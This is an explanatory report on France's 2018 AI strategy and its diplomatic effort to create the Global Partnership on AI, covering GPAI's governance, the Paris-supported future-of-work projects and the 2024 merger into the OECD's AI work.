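# France's national AI strategy and the Global Partnership on AI

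## Why did France and Canada propose an international body on AI, and how did it become GPAI?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, in French PMIA) is an intergovernmental body that brings together experts from research, industry, civil society and government to work on the responsible use of AI. France and Canada proposed it in 2018, and it launched on 15 June 2020 with fifteen members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) provided for a secretariat at the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies) and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris. Inria,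 France's national research institute for digital science and technology, took on the Paris centre. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI policy and kept its name. Writers on EU law also use "GPAI" for an unrelated term, "general-purpose AI".

President Emmanuel Macron first asked for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments under the United Nations. After two years of negotiation, the founders of GPAI instead set it up in 2020 to run applied projects in support of principles that the OECD had written.

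### The French strategy of March 2018

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to work out an AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani's team travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin and Tel Aviv, among other places, and reported in March 2018. Villani wrote that Silicon Valley was still the political and economic centre of AI and that investment had reached extraordinary sums, notably in China. His main concern was that the countries leading in AI would capture much of the value of the systems they transformed and also control those systems, leaving other countries less independent. France and Europe had to invent their own model, though not necessarily a "European Google", according to Mission Villani's summary of the report, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018).

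Macron turned the report into a national strategy on 29 March 2018, in a speech at the Collège de France, and gave it the English title "AI for Humanity". The strategy had €1.5 billion of public money for 2018–2022. At a parliamentary hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), Pailhès, the strategy's national coordinator, said about €700 million of this was for research, €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy. Inria was to coordinate the national research programme. To show the scale of the competition, Pailhès also quoted a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing some $13.5 billion in AI over three years.

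Pailhès was the national AI coordinator, a post Villani had recommended. The coordinator's job was to coordinate the ministries' work on AI. Research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration each had a team of five to ten people, and Pailhès tracked their progress in a spreadsheet of about sixty lines. The coordinator also handled subjects that no ministry was responsible for, notably ethics. The plan for an international body was part of the strategy's work on ethics, and by September 2019 it was taking up more of Pailhès's attention than anything else in that area.

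Pailhès linked the diplomatic project to the two main aims of the strategy, which otherwise dealt with research chairs and supercomputers. France wanted to keep the economic value of AI in France, and it wanted a European ethical model to withstand influences that Pailhès described as very political when they came from Asia and very commercial when they came from North America. Macron had made a similar case in an interview with *Wired* at the launch. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) summarised him as wanting France in a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China, but also thinking that AI could jeopardise democracy and that citizens would demand to know what was behind the algorithms in their lives. France could not match American or Chinese spending, and an international body was a much cheaper way to press its view of how AI should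 develop.

Macron's call for an IPCC for AI dates from the same launch. *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press kit the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research published that November, lists a "GIEC de l'IA" among the priorities of AI for Humanity (GIEC is the French abbreviation for the IPCC). The ministry described it as independent global expertise that could inform democratic debate and monitor ethical questions. In *AI & Global Governance*, Nicolas Miailhe (2018), co-founder of the AI governance think tank The Future Society, also dated Macron's proposal to the strategy's release in March. On this evidence, France proposed the idea about ten weeks before it became a joint proposal with Canada.

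### A panel on the model of the IPCC

Canada was a convenient partner for France. It had its own national AI strategy, worth C$125 million, and it held the 2018 presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. France held the presidency in 2019, so the two governments could keep the proposal on the G7's agenda for two years in a row.

France and Canada announced their proposal on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministers Navdeep Bains and Frédérique Vidal called for an "international study group" of government experts and recognised figures from science, industry and civil society. The group would have a small permanent structure and "must be able to work independently". It would analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information needed to understand where AI is heading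 and the effects of its use. A task force was to recommend the details by the end of the year.

Macron made the plan more ambitious in November, in a speech to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting held in Paris. The speech dealt mainly with threats to the internet and how to regulate it. In one passage, he contrasted a "Californian" internet, controlled by private companies that nobody elected, with a Chinese one controlled by the state. Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, promised to use France's G7 presidency to lead the creation of an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. He said the new body should have a large scope, with support from the OECD on innovation and from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, on ethics.

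The mandate followed on 6 December 2018 and named the body the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). According to the text published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, the panel's central task was to produce analysis that would "guide AI policy development" and help countries adopt the technology responsibly. It would produce reports and assessments at its members' request and set up working groups to share information. It would also follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD, the United Nations and national governments, look for gaps and help to coordinate. Its broad scope covered scientific advances, economic transformation, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity, with illustrative themes ranging from data collection and privacy to the future of work and "Governance, Laws and Justice".

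Miailhe argued that the IPCC model would add a shared base of facts. Climate change and AI both involve complex systems and great uncertainty, and the IPCC had shown that a large body of scientists could build an international consensus, which governments later used as the basis for negotiating the Paris Agreement. Miailhe also noted that critics had faulted the IPCC for expressing degrees of certainty imprecisely and for being too insensitive to political and cultural context. An AI panel would need to be even more careful than the IPCC with "grey literature", meaning work outside peer-reviewed journals, because so much writing on AI is of that kind and some of it is fear-mongering.

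The resemblance to the IPCC was limited from the start. The IPCC works under the United Nations, but Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018) reported that Mounir Mahjoubi, then France's digital minister, expected the new panel to include G7 and EU countries. A panel that writes assessments at its members' request also lets governments choose the questions. Bains and Vidal had insisted in June that the experts be able to work independently, but the December mandate does not require this.

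In May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, the two governments published a draft declaration for the panel. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists ten values that participants would commit to, including a human-centric approach grounded in human rights, the transparency of AI systems, and the protection of democratic institutions. It also describes a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual meeting of experts. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, which left the United States as the only G7 country not on the list. In the French version of the release, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019), Cédric O, who had succeeded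 Mahjoubi, spoke of rallying other countries to the initiative, especially the rest of the G7. The plan was to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

### Biarritz and the Paris forum

The Biarritz summit ended with an agreement to create the body, which fully launched ten months later. A month after the summit, Pailhès told the Assemblée nationale that France had secured the support of G7 members and that Canada and the OECD had also reached an agreement. He already used the new name, Global Partnership on AI, but still described the body as the "IPCC of artificial intelligence". French officials evidently did not think they had given up the original idea.

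Others were already uneasy about who would control the body. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), published in *Nature* in August, urged governments to support the group and shield it from undue influence. In September, Pailhès described it as a source of independent world expertise, which partly met that demand. But according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019), the negotiators' blueprint that autumn placed the expert groups under a ruling council that included government ministers. This design is reasonable if governments are to use the body's work, but ministers who oversee experts can also steer them.

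France meanwhile organised a conference to give the new body scientific weight and gather ideas for a first work programme. The Global Forum on AI for Humanity met at the Institut de France in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019, and Pailhès expected 300 leading scientists to attend. Macron addressed the forum on its last day and announced that Inria would coordinate the French partners. He said GPAI's purpose was to encourage debate and, with luck, reach consensus on the main issues, because it was "impossible to leave the floor to private players" or to governments that did not share "our common values".

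The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, complained that the invitation-only forum had left out most of humanity. He found no speakers based in Africa or Latin America, and none from Asia except Japan. A panel of seven men directly followed a session on bias in AI, and when someone in the audience raised this, the panellists mentioned a woman who had been unable to come. The large technology companies were absent too, apart from two speakers with ties to Facebook and Microsoft laboratories. Geist accepted that some people would prefer to leave them out, but argued that a global policy needs companies and NGOs in the room. Céline Castets-Renard, another law professor, commented under the post that she had stayed away for this reason. GPAI's founding membership in 2020 addressed the complaint only partly at best, since it included India, Mexico, South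 Korea and Singapore but no country from Africa or South America.

Governments also had doubts. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, told Science|Business that Japan was not yet taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He pointed to UNESCO, which has 193 member governments, as another possible forum for the discussion. Japan's hesitation was a poor sign for a project that depended on other countries joining, since Japan had chaired the G20 that year and had expressed interest in May.

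### Why the United States refused, and why it joined

The American government raised a more serious objection, arguing that the partnership paid too much attention to regulation and would hold back innovation, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) adds that White House officials feared damage to American technology firms, even though the body could issue only non-binding recommendations and had no power over private companies. The Paris forum makes this fear easier to understand. According to Geist, Macron repeatedly criticised global technology companies there, and the French government was presenting its approach to AI regulation as a "third way" between the American and Chinese ones.

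In January 2020, Cédric O warned in response that if the United States stayed out, it would help China export its authoritarian use of AI. He told *Wired* that Western countries that did not want a Chinese model needed "some rules that must be common".

The United States reversed its position and joined GPAI on 28 May 2020, at a virtual meeting of G7 technology ministers. It was the last G7 country to join. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave reasons much like O's. He accused China of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, said that Chinese firms were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, and called GPAI an important check on China's approach. The pandemic provided a first joint task, the responsible use of AI against the coronavirus.

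Kratsios had also obtained an assurance about GPAI's role. He told the Associated Press that the Americans had worked hard to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking ...". Washington therefore accepted O's premise about China and a common front of democracies, but not his conclusion that GPAI should write that front's rules.

### What changed between 2018 and 2020

The 2018 mandate had directed the panel towards "AI policy development" and made reports and assessments its main product. Neither appears in GPAI's founding statement of 15 June 2020. The fifteen founders wanted GPAI to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied activities, and expected its working groups to carry out or assess practical projects. They credited the OECD with "international AI policy leadership" and GPAI with "scientific and technical work"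 that would strengthen the evidence for policy. The four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Law and justice, a theme suggested in 2018, did not get a group.

The founders also replaced the ten values that France and Canada had drafted in May 2019 with a commitment to human rights and democratic values as set out in the OECD's Recommendation on AI. That Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, which 42 countries had adopted, also in May 2019. The United States was one of them, so the founding statement did not commit it to any new values.

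American pressure in the spring of 2020 does not explain all of this. The new name was in use by September 2019, and the blueprint under discussion that November, with many details still open, already had the OECD as secretariat and the same four themes for the working groups. Washington's entry confirmed the direction the design was already taking, although the negotiators may well have chosen it with a reluctant United States in mind. France still gained a good deal from two years of diplomacy. Every G7 country had joined, and the secretariat and one of the two centres were to be in Paris. The centres were to support the working groups' projects and organise a yearly meeting of all the experts, the first of which Canada would host in December 2020.

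## How did France steer GPAI from Paris, and what did the Paris working groups produce?

GPAI's rules let governments control what its experts studied but left the findings to the experts. France had more ways than most members to influence the choice of projects, because it hosted one of the two centres, sat on the main committee from the start and chaired GPAI for a year. But the experts in the future of work group, the better documented of the two Paris groups, came mostly from other countries and proposed their projects themselves.

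### Who decided what

The Council, made up of ministers or deputy ministers from every member, set GPAI's direction and decided which countries could join. Under it, a Steering Committee of five governments and six non-government members drew up the work plan, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). All 100 to 150 experts belonged to a plenary, which met at least once a year and elected its own chair. Governments had nominated most of the experts, but in 2021 GPAI admitted its first 15 self-nominated ones. Experts took part as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and GPAI expected six to eight hours of unpaid work a month from them.

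The OECD secretariat served the Council and the Steering Committee, and two centres supported the experts. The Paris centre supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, along with a subgroup on pandemics. Having the secretariat in Paris gave France no special control over it, since all members were expected to fund it equally and it had to stay out of the substance of the experts' work.

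The Council revised the rules in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the Steering Committee had six governments and six experts, with one government seat reserved for an emerging or developing country. A contested decision needed a two-thirds majority, so neither the governments nor the experts could win a vote alone.

### From proposal to publication

Under the 2022 rules, the experts' plenary suggested themes each year, the country next in line for the Council chair turned them into a proposal, and ministers approved it. The working groups then proposed projects, following guidance from the Steering Committee. The committee combined the proposals into a single work plan, consulting the relevant group about any changes. The Executive Council, made up of government officials, approved the plan and, with it, each project.

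The working group then picked at least three of its experts to lead the project. The leads sent drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, but the final text needed only their own approval and a review by the plenary before it went to the Council, where ministers would "welcome and discuss" it but could not rewrite it. The text had to carry a disclaimer stating whose views it contained. A government that disliked a line of research therefore had its best chance to stop it before the work began.

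Volunteers with about a day a month to spare could not run projects alone, so they relied on the centres. According to the June 2020 launch announcement, reproduced in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the centres would give "administrative and research support". They planned the groups' meetings and could accept money for projects and contract outside researchers and suppliers. In 2021 they ran the competition for self-nominated experts, before the Steering Committee made its selection. The 2022 rules renamed them "Expert Support Centres" and described their purpose as "operational and administrative assistance", a more modest wording than in 2020.

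### What France could influence

France's most lasting advantage was the Paris centre. The secretariat's budget didn't cover the centres, so the countries that set them up had to fund them, though other contributors could fund individual projects. GPAI gives no figure for the Paris centre's budget or staff. France had placed the centre at Inria, a public research institute, so Inria staff organised the daily work of two of the four working groups. This arrangement later contributed to complaints that two countries controlled GPAI's work.

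The other members had some protection. Under the 2022 rules, the Executive Council assigned working groups to centres and could give the centres "substantive guidance and direction". Any single member could block a centre's planned partnership if it involved outside funding or other significant support. Members could also offer their own national AI institutes to support particular projects, if the Executive Council agreed.

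France also had a seat on the Steering Committee. In his message to the first GPAI summit, *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2020), Macron welcomed Italy, Japan and the United States as newly elected members who would work alongside France and Canada. The seat gave France only one of eleven voices on the work plan and the guidance to experts. The 2022 revision made the seat less secure by reserving three of the government places for the current, previous and next chairs of the Council and leaving the Executive Council to fill the others. After its year as outgoing chair, France would need the other members' support to stay.

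Renaud Vedel, who became national AI coordinator in March 2020, co-chaired the committee during the French term with Joanna Shields, the head of the company BenevolentAI, whom the experts had elected. Vedel was a prefect who had spent nine years in the national police force and then advised the prime minister on home affairs, security and intelligence, according to GPAI's *Renaud Vedel*. The committee turned experts' proposals into a programme, and Vedel's two roles made it easy for France to connect that programme with its national strategy. The connection therefore depended heavily on him. By 2 September 2022, with more than two months of the French term left, the economy ministry was advertising for his successor as coordinator, according to ActuIA's *SGPI*.

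France took over the Council chair from Canada at the Paris summit on 11 November 2021 and held it until the Tokyo summit a year later. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) describes the summit as the end of Canada's term, and its *Le ministre Champagne participe au Sommet de Paris du Partenariat mondial* adds that the minister formally handed over to France at the opening ceremony. ActuIA, a French trade publication, had given a different timeline in December 2020, writing that Canada would keep the presidency until autumn 2021 and that France would assume it in 2022. Cédric O, the digital minister who had campaigned for American membership, was the first to hold the chair for France.

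The chair ran Council meetings and spoke publicly for the members, but it could decide little alone because disputed decisions went to a vote. Under the 2022 rules, the incoming chair had the right to propose the next year's themes, but the Council adopted those rules only as the French term ended.

France probably had the most freedom to steer GPAI when it hosted the Paris summit on 11 and 12 November 2021. The programme included reports on ten projects from that year's work plan, according to Inria Chile's *GPAI 2021* (2021), and France added sessions of its own. Francis Bach, a researcher at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure, gave the keynote. Inria Chile organised a session on AI in Latin America, a region that had no speakers at the Paris forum two years earlier. Other sessions covered Earth observation and the UN's development goals, the latter held jointly with the Paris Peace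 Forum.

The session on regulation was the most politically interesting. The United States had joined GPAI on the understanding that it would not make policy, and GPAI's projects kept to that. As host, France could still put regulation on the programme. ActuIA (2021), in a sponsored article, lists a panel that included Lucilla Sioli of the European Commission, which was then preparing the EU's AI regulation, and Lynne Parker of the White House's AI office. The ninety-minute discussion produced no commitments, but it came closer than most of GPAI's formal work to what Macron had wanted from an international body.

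### Who chose the projects

In the future of work group, the experts seem to have made most of the choices. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) states that they "collectively decided" on their two projects for the year, following guidance from the Steering Committee. Only two of the group's 34 experts were listed under France, and its co-chairs that year came from German and Japanese research institutes. Three projects were under way by 2022. Yann Ferguson, a sociologist in Toulouse, led the study of workplaces, Mark Graham of Oxford led the project on fair work, and Uday Desai, an Indian engineering professor, led the "Living Lab".

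The innovation and commercialisation group drew more heavily on companies. Its panel at the Paris summit included people from Atos, ServiceNow and Preferred Networks, as well as Françoise Soulié of Hub France IA, a French association, and Laurence Liew of AI Singapore.

France may have steered GPAI's work in one case. In 2022, while Vedel was co-chair, the Steering Committee told the future of work group to include education and training in its plans for 2023. In October 2019, Macron had made training the first priority for the next phase of France's own strategy, according to the newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019). But every member had also committed to the OECD AI Principles, under which governments should equip people with AI skills, so the committee could have chosen this subject without French pressure. The experts responded with projects that were not French.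 One was a course on explainable AI for health workers, proposed with universities in Bologna and Milan. The other was a design framework that was developed outside GPAI and drew on work by Polish members of the group.

### AI in real workplaces

In Ferguson's project, experts studied how organisations bring AI into jobs and how this affects the people who do them. They wanted evidence because much of the existing debate was about forecasts of how many jobs AI would destroy. Their questionnaire dealt with one AI application at a time and covered the reasons for adopting it, workers' part in its design, how people interact with it, ethical questions, and its effects on jobs and organisation.

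GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) draws on 53 cases collected in about two months. In these cases, AI seldom replaced workers outright, and organisations mostly wanted it to support their staff. Jobs could still be lost indirectly, and a later French summary of the study mentions employers who stopped hiring temporary staff, cut work at outside suppliers, or filled posts with existing employees instead of recruiting. Workers helped design the systems, but employers rarely involved unions or other staff representatives. Many private-sector respondents saw ethics as an intellectual concern with little bearing on operations, while those in the public sector took it more seriously, especially on discrimination.

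These findings need some caution because of who supplied them. The experts had looked for varied cases rather than a representative sample. Most respondents were directors, managers or designers, and many were committed to developing AI and saw it as an opportunity. They were often describing systems they had built or bought themselves, though they may well have been right that AI made work less tedious. More than half of the cases in the 2020 catalogue came from Western Europe and none came from Africa or Latin America, an imbalance the experts acknowledged. These limits make it harder to accept GPAI's statement a year later that its collection of cases "ensures it will be neutral and trustworthy".

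In 2021 the group recruited five students as "GPAI Junior Investigators" to interview companies in Canada, France, Italy and Spain. They added 30 cases, bringing the catalogue to 84. Most of the AI systems they examined were trials, and most trials worked, but few went into regular use because they disrupted the way people worked. At a nuclear power plant, a tool for analysing incidents put an unmanageable mental strain on the technician. A dairy business found that using AI to detect bacteria made it too complicated to establish who was responsible for contamination. In another case, a voice assistant saved time, but workers then talked to each other less and spent longer in a noisy room.

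The experts concluded that companies should plan for these problems during a trial as well as test how well the software performs. They also recommended general AI training that is independent of a product's designers, because workers trained by the designers were less able to help shape the system. For fairness, they wanted independent ethics committees to follow projects, with help from public authorities because the market does not always demand or pay for such oversight. The advice is practical, but 30 interviews cannot show how common the problems are.

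By November 2022, new interviews in Japan and Germany and some French cases had brought the catalogue to almost 140 cases, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2022). All the cases predate the release of ChatGPT later that month. The group had also planned an online observation platform where others could consult the cases, but it had postponed the prototype and its promotion to concentrate on the students. The student community outlasted the working group that started it, and by 2026 it connected students on three continents, according to *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*.

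### Principles for fair work

Graham's project started from the complaint that the AI ethics principles published by governments, companies and even the Vatican were non-binding and too general to enforce. The principles also offered little on pay, conditions and job quality, and workers had had little part in writing them. The group wanted standards that someone could measure in a given workplace.

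GPAI funded a postdoctoral researcher, Callum Cant, whom Oxford hired in September 2021, to help review the existing principles. Cant wrote a new set, and he and his colleagues tested a first draft in long interviews with 21 people from around the world and then in a focus group. They rewrote the draft and sent it out as a survey, which 117 people completed. Those consulted included Uber, Microsoft and the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work.

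The result was ten principles, each with a rationale and benchmarks. Some, such as those on explainability, safety and the fair use of data, resemble other AI guidelines. Others are specific to work: employers should create lasting jobs, avoid deploying AI where it is inappropriate, and strengthen workers' collective voice. The last of these is notable because the group had one trade unionist among its 34 experts in 2021, though it had three among 36 a year later.

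Consultation could show only that the people asked found the principles acceptable, so the group proposed to study how they worked in practice. In 2023 it would follow one organisation as it adopted the principles and score at least four well-known employers that used AI heavily. The Paris centre also planned a session on AI production networks and fair working conditions for that year's summit, according to CEIMIA's *GPAI Summit 2023*.

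### The Living Lab

The Living Lab was the group's most ambitious project and, by the end of 2022, its least advanced. A living lab is a place where researchers, companies and users test a technology together in realistic conditions. In 2020 the experts imagined a mainly virtual one, connected to physical labs around the world, where workers could try AI tools and companies could get advice.

Their November 2021 timetable set out a website in 2022, interactive tools from late 2022 and a platform for joint projects in the second half of 2023. For the Tokyo summit, students and researchers in India and France built a prototype, the "Mini Living Lab", from open-source components. The planned contents were mostly reference material, such as workplace cases, videos and national reports, along with chatbots and a video link between participating labs. The project was meant to have companies and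 their workers run experiments, but GPAI reports none.

### Did LaborIA grow out of GPAI?

One week after the Paris summit, on 19 November 2021, labour minister Élisabeth Borne signed an agreement with Inria to create LaborIA, a laboratory on AI and work. The Ministère du Travail (2021) promised to fund it for five years, and Matrice, an innovation institute in Paris, was to run it. Matrice would first survey companies and then, from September 2022, start six-month experiments in workplaces. ActuIA later reported that the survey would cover about 250 firms.

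The plan closely resembled that of the GPAI group, which also wanted to observe workplaces first and experiment afterwards. In 2020 the group had suggested that governments and companies might help set up physical living labs in different regions, and LaborIA called itself a "living lab". ActuIA wrote in 2022 that LaborIA's creation "responds to the recommendations" of GPAI's future of work group. The ministry's announcement contains no such claim, and the closest statement in it is from Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, who called the project consistent with the commitments made in GPAI.

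Once LaborIA existed, it certainly used GPAI's work. Its first literature review, *Contextes mondial et français pour le développement et le déploiement de l'intelligence* (2022), spends several pages on the 53 workplace cases and reports their limits fairly, including the shortage of answers from ordinary employees. GPAI's experts worked with LaborIA throughout 2022. Ferguson later became its scientific director, a post he held at Inria in February 2025 while still a GPAI expert, according to the Ministère du Travail's *L'IA et l'avenir du travail* (2025). LaborIA shared an institute, a method and eventually a leading researcher with the GPAI study, and is the best-documented case of the Paris groups' work being used in France. Only ActuIA's account supports the stronger claim that the ministry created LaborIA because GPAI's experts had recommended it.

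## Why was GPAI merged into the OECD's AI work, and what did France give up?

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme because talks on hosting its secretariat failed and the old hosting agreement was about to expire. France kept its centre at Inria and, like every other member, gained the power to block anything published in GPAI's name. In return it gave up a system in which experts, supported from Paris and Montreal, published findings that governments could not rewrite.

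### Six months to find a new structure

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. The members tried to negotiate a replacement in 2023 but failed, according to GPAI's concept note on the merger, dated 26 June 2024 (GPAI, 2024). The old arrangement continued until 30 June 2024. Neither the concept note nor CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), which describes a year "marked by negotiations" between the members and the OECD, explains why the talks failed.

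Meeting in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, ministers still publicly promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", according to GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). That month the members appointed a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI. But they had no long-term home for the secretariat, so they agreed to the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future.

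Eighteen members initially took part in the group, which met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council a choice between keeping GPAI's structure with a secretariat outside the OECD and creating a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. It asked for a design that would keep the GPAI brand, include more countries, serve the members and involve the experts and centres.

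GPAI's stated reasons were lower costs and less duplication. Of the 28 countries in GPAI, 22 also belonged to the OECD, which had its own network of AI experts. Setting up a secretariat elsewhere would have meant finding a host, staff and money in less than four months, and might also have worried the United States. Officials involved in the 2020 negotiations said that the United States had backed GPAI only once it was clear that the OECD would host the secretariat, according to an article republished by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank (ITIF, 2020).

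The last steps were hurried. The Executive Council approved the plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as consent. The change took effect on 1 July, and ministers announced it in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The integrated partnership began with 44 countries, according to the OECD's announcement (2024).

The merger is better described as the OECD absorbing GPAI and keeping the GPAI name, although India, which chaired GPAI, presented it as an expansion of GPAI. The new body operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, and all 16 countries that the merger added were OECD members. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that Indian officials had spent six months negotiating to bring OECD countries into GPAI and give developing countries a larger role. The share of members from outside the OECD (Argentina,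 Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) fell from 6 of 28 to 6 of 44.

### What had gone wrong?

Andrew Wyckoff gave a much fuller explanation in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* in September 2024. He knew GPAI well but was not a neutral observer. He had run the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate from July 2009 to July 2023, according to Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023), and Brookings' profile *Andrew Wyckoff* lists GPAI among the bodies he hosted there. The article praises OECD AI work that he largely directed and presents the merger as the solution to GPAI's problems. It also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, so its account of GPAI's origins should be read with some care.

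Wyckoff argued that France and Canada had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and had welcomed the OECD mainly because it was legally and administratively convenient. Their two centres oversaw the working groups, so the two countries in effect ran all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of it, and outside bodies had no clear way to contribute.

The hosting agreement supports this point, since France and Canada were the only governments party to it. The concept note offers less support, because when GPAI repeatedly promised "equal footing" there, it was mainly reassuring countries outside the OECD that they would have the same rights as OECD members. Wyckoff also overstated the founders' control, since every project needed the Executive Council's approval. By the end of 2023 the members had added the Tokyo centre, and 59 government delegates from 18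 countries had helped plan projects at a workshop in Montreal, although the Montreal and Paris centres organised it.

Wyckoff also considered funding a weakness. He wrote that governments found it "nearly impossible" to fund a centre belonging to another government. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff changes. He estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

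CEIMIA's figures contradict the claim about the centres, at least for Montreal. By March 2024, CEIMIA had secured C$5.4 million from the British government and C$1.5 million from Singapore. But CEIMIA is a non-profit organisation, and the difficulty may well have been greater for Inria, a state institute. The British and Singaporean money also went to particular projects, such as one on privacy technology, and a centre cannot easily rely on such grants to employ permanent staff. The merger did not change any of this, because the concept note left each country to fund its own centre.

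Wyckoff considered confusion about GPAI's mission the most fundamental problem. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted them to supply practical tools for policies that governments would make elsewhere. He blamed this mismatch for frustration among the experts and "a dearth of useful outputs".

GPAI's publicity had encouraged the experts' expectations. In its 2021 FAQ, GPAI described its task as assessing "scientific, technical, and socio-economic information" on AI's impacts and mentioned "options for adaptation and mitigation". This wording closely follows the IPCC's mandate, although the founders had dropped assessments from GPAI's mission the year before. The complaint about outputs is harder to judge. CEIMIA counted 50 outputs from 28 projects by March 2024, including some outside GPAI, and considered 34 of them practical.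 The count doesn't measure how useful they were, but LaborIA's use of the workplace study suggests that people in government read at least some of the Paris work.

### Who decides now

Under the concept note, the Plenary makes the decisions. It includes all members and meets at least twice a year. It adopts the work programme and budget, admits new members and approves publications, always by consensus. The centres, the expert group chairs and representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend as observers, who can speak but have no part in decisions. The first Plenary met at the OECD in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to Matthew DeMello's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*.

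A Steering Group prepares proposals between these meetings, about once a month. Its members are interested governments, the European Union, the centres, the expert chairs and the other outside groups, and any of them can propose a project. The group cannot make decisions, so the experts lost the power they had on the old Steering Committee to block a contested work plan.

Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year. They set the general direction, endorse the Plenary's decisions and are expected to adopt a declaration. The Council's chair also chairs the Plenary and the Steering Group, sometimes with a co-chair.

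GPAI's experts joined those of the OECD's network, ONE AI, in a single expert community. Governments nominate its members, and the OECD Secretariat coordinates it and can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions and gender.

The experts lost the final say over the text of their reports in the merger. The Secretariat now drafts an outline with the relevant experts and presents it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary must approve the report before the OECD publishes it with both logos.

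The new rules did not apply to some work already under way. In December 2024 the future of work group, which Inria had supported, released GPAI's *Generative AI and the future of work global dialogue* (2024). It carried a notice that GPAI and OECD members had not approved it, because the experts had planned it before the merger. The working group itself had agreed to publish it.

The new system also has advantages for France. France can now hold up a report on its own, a veto it lacked on the old Steering Committee, though 43 other governments have the same veto. The Plenary can publish policy analysis and guidance, which is closer to what France and Canada first proposed than GPAI's practical projects were.

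### Who pays

GPAI put the existing contribution to its secretariat at €54,000 a year. If all 29 members had paid that, the total would have been about €1.6 million, far below Wyckoff's minimum for a new body. Since the merger, the Secretariat has relied mainly on the OECD's core budget for AI, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members that do not contribute to the core budget pay an annual fee, initially €20,000. At that rate, the six members outside the OECD would pay about €120,000 a year in total.

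France pays no separate GPAI fee under this system. The members also no longer need the kind of hosting agreement they had failed to negotiate, because the OECD's financial rules apply. They did accept one limit on their equality, since the Plenary approves the partnership's budget but only OECD members adopt the overall OECD budget that includes it.

### What Inria can still do

Inria now has a seat on the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary. It can propose projects and argue for them before governments, whereas the 2022 rules gave the centres a mainly administrative role. On 4 June 2024, the Executive Council made its approval of the merger conditional on a clearer description of the centres' role. The *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* promised the centres an "active role" (GPAI, 2024).

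The new role carries less authority than that phrase suggests. The Secretariat now coordinates the working groups, including those Inria used to support. Inria can still lead practical projects and innovation workshops, but it needs the Plenary's approval to publish results under the GPAI name. France must also continue to fund the centre.

The concept note offers Inria another route, since the centres and experts can work outside the official programme under an affiliated label with a distinct logo and colours. They must first inform the members through the Secretariat, and the members then have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of the label. GPAI did not say what happens if a government objects. The partnership's budget cannot pay for these projects.

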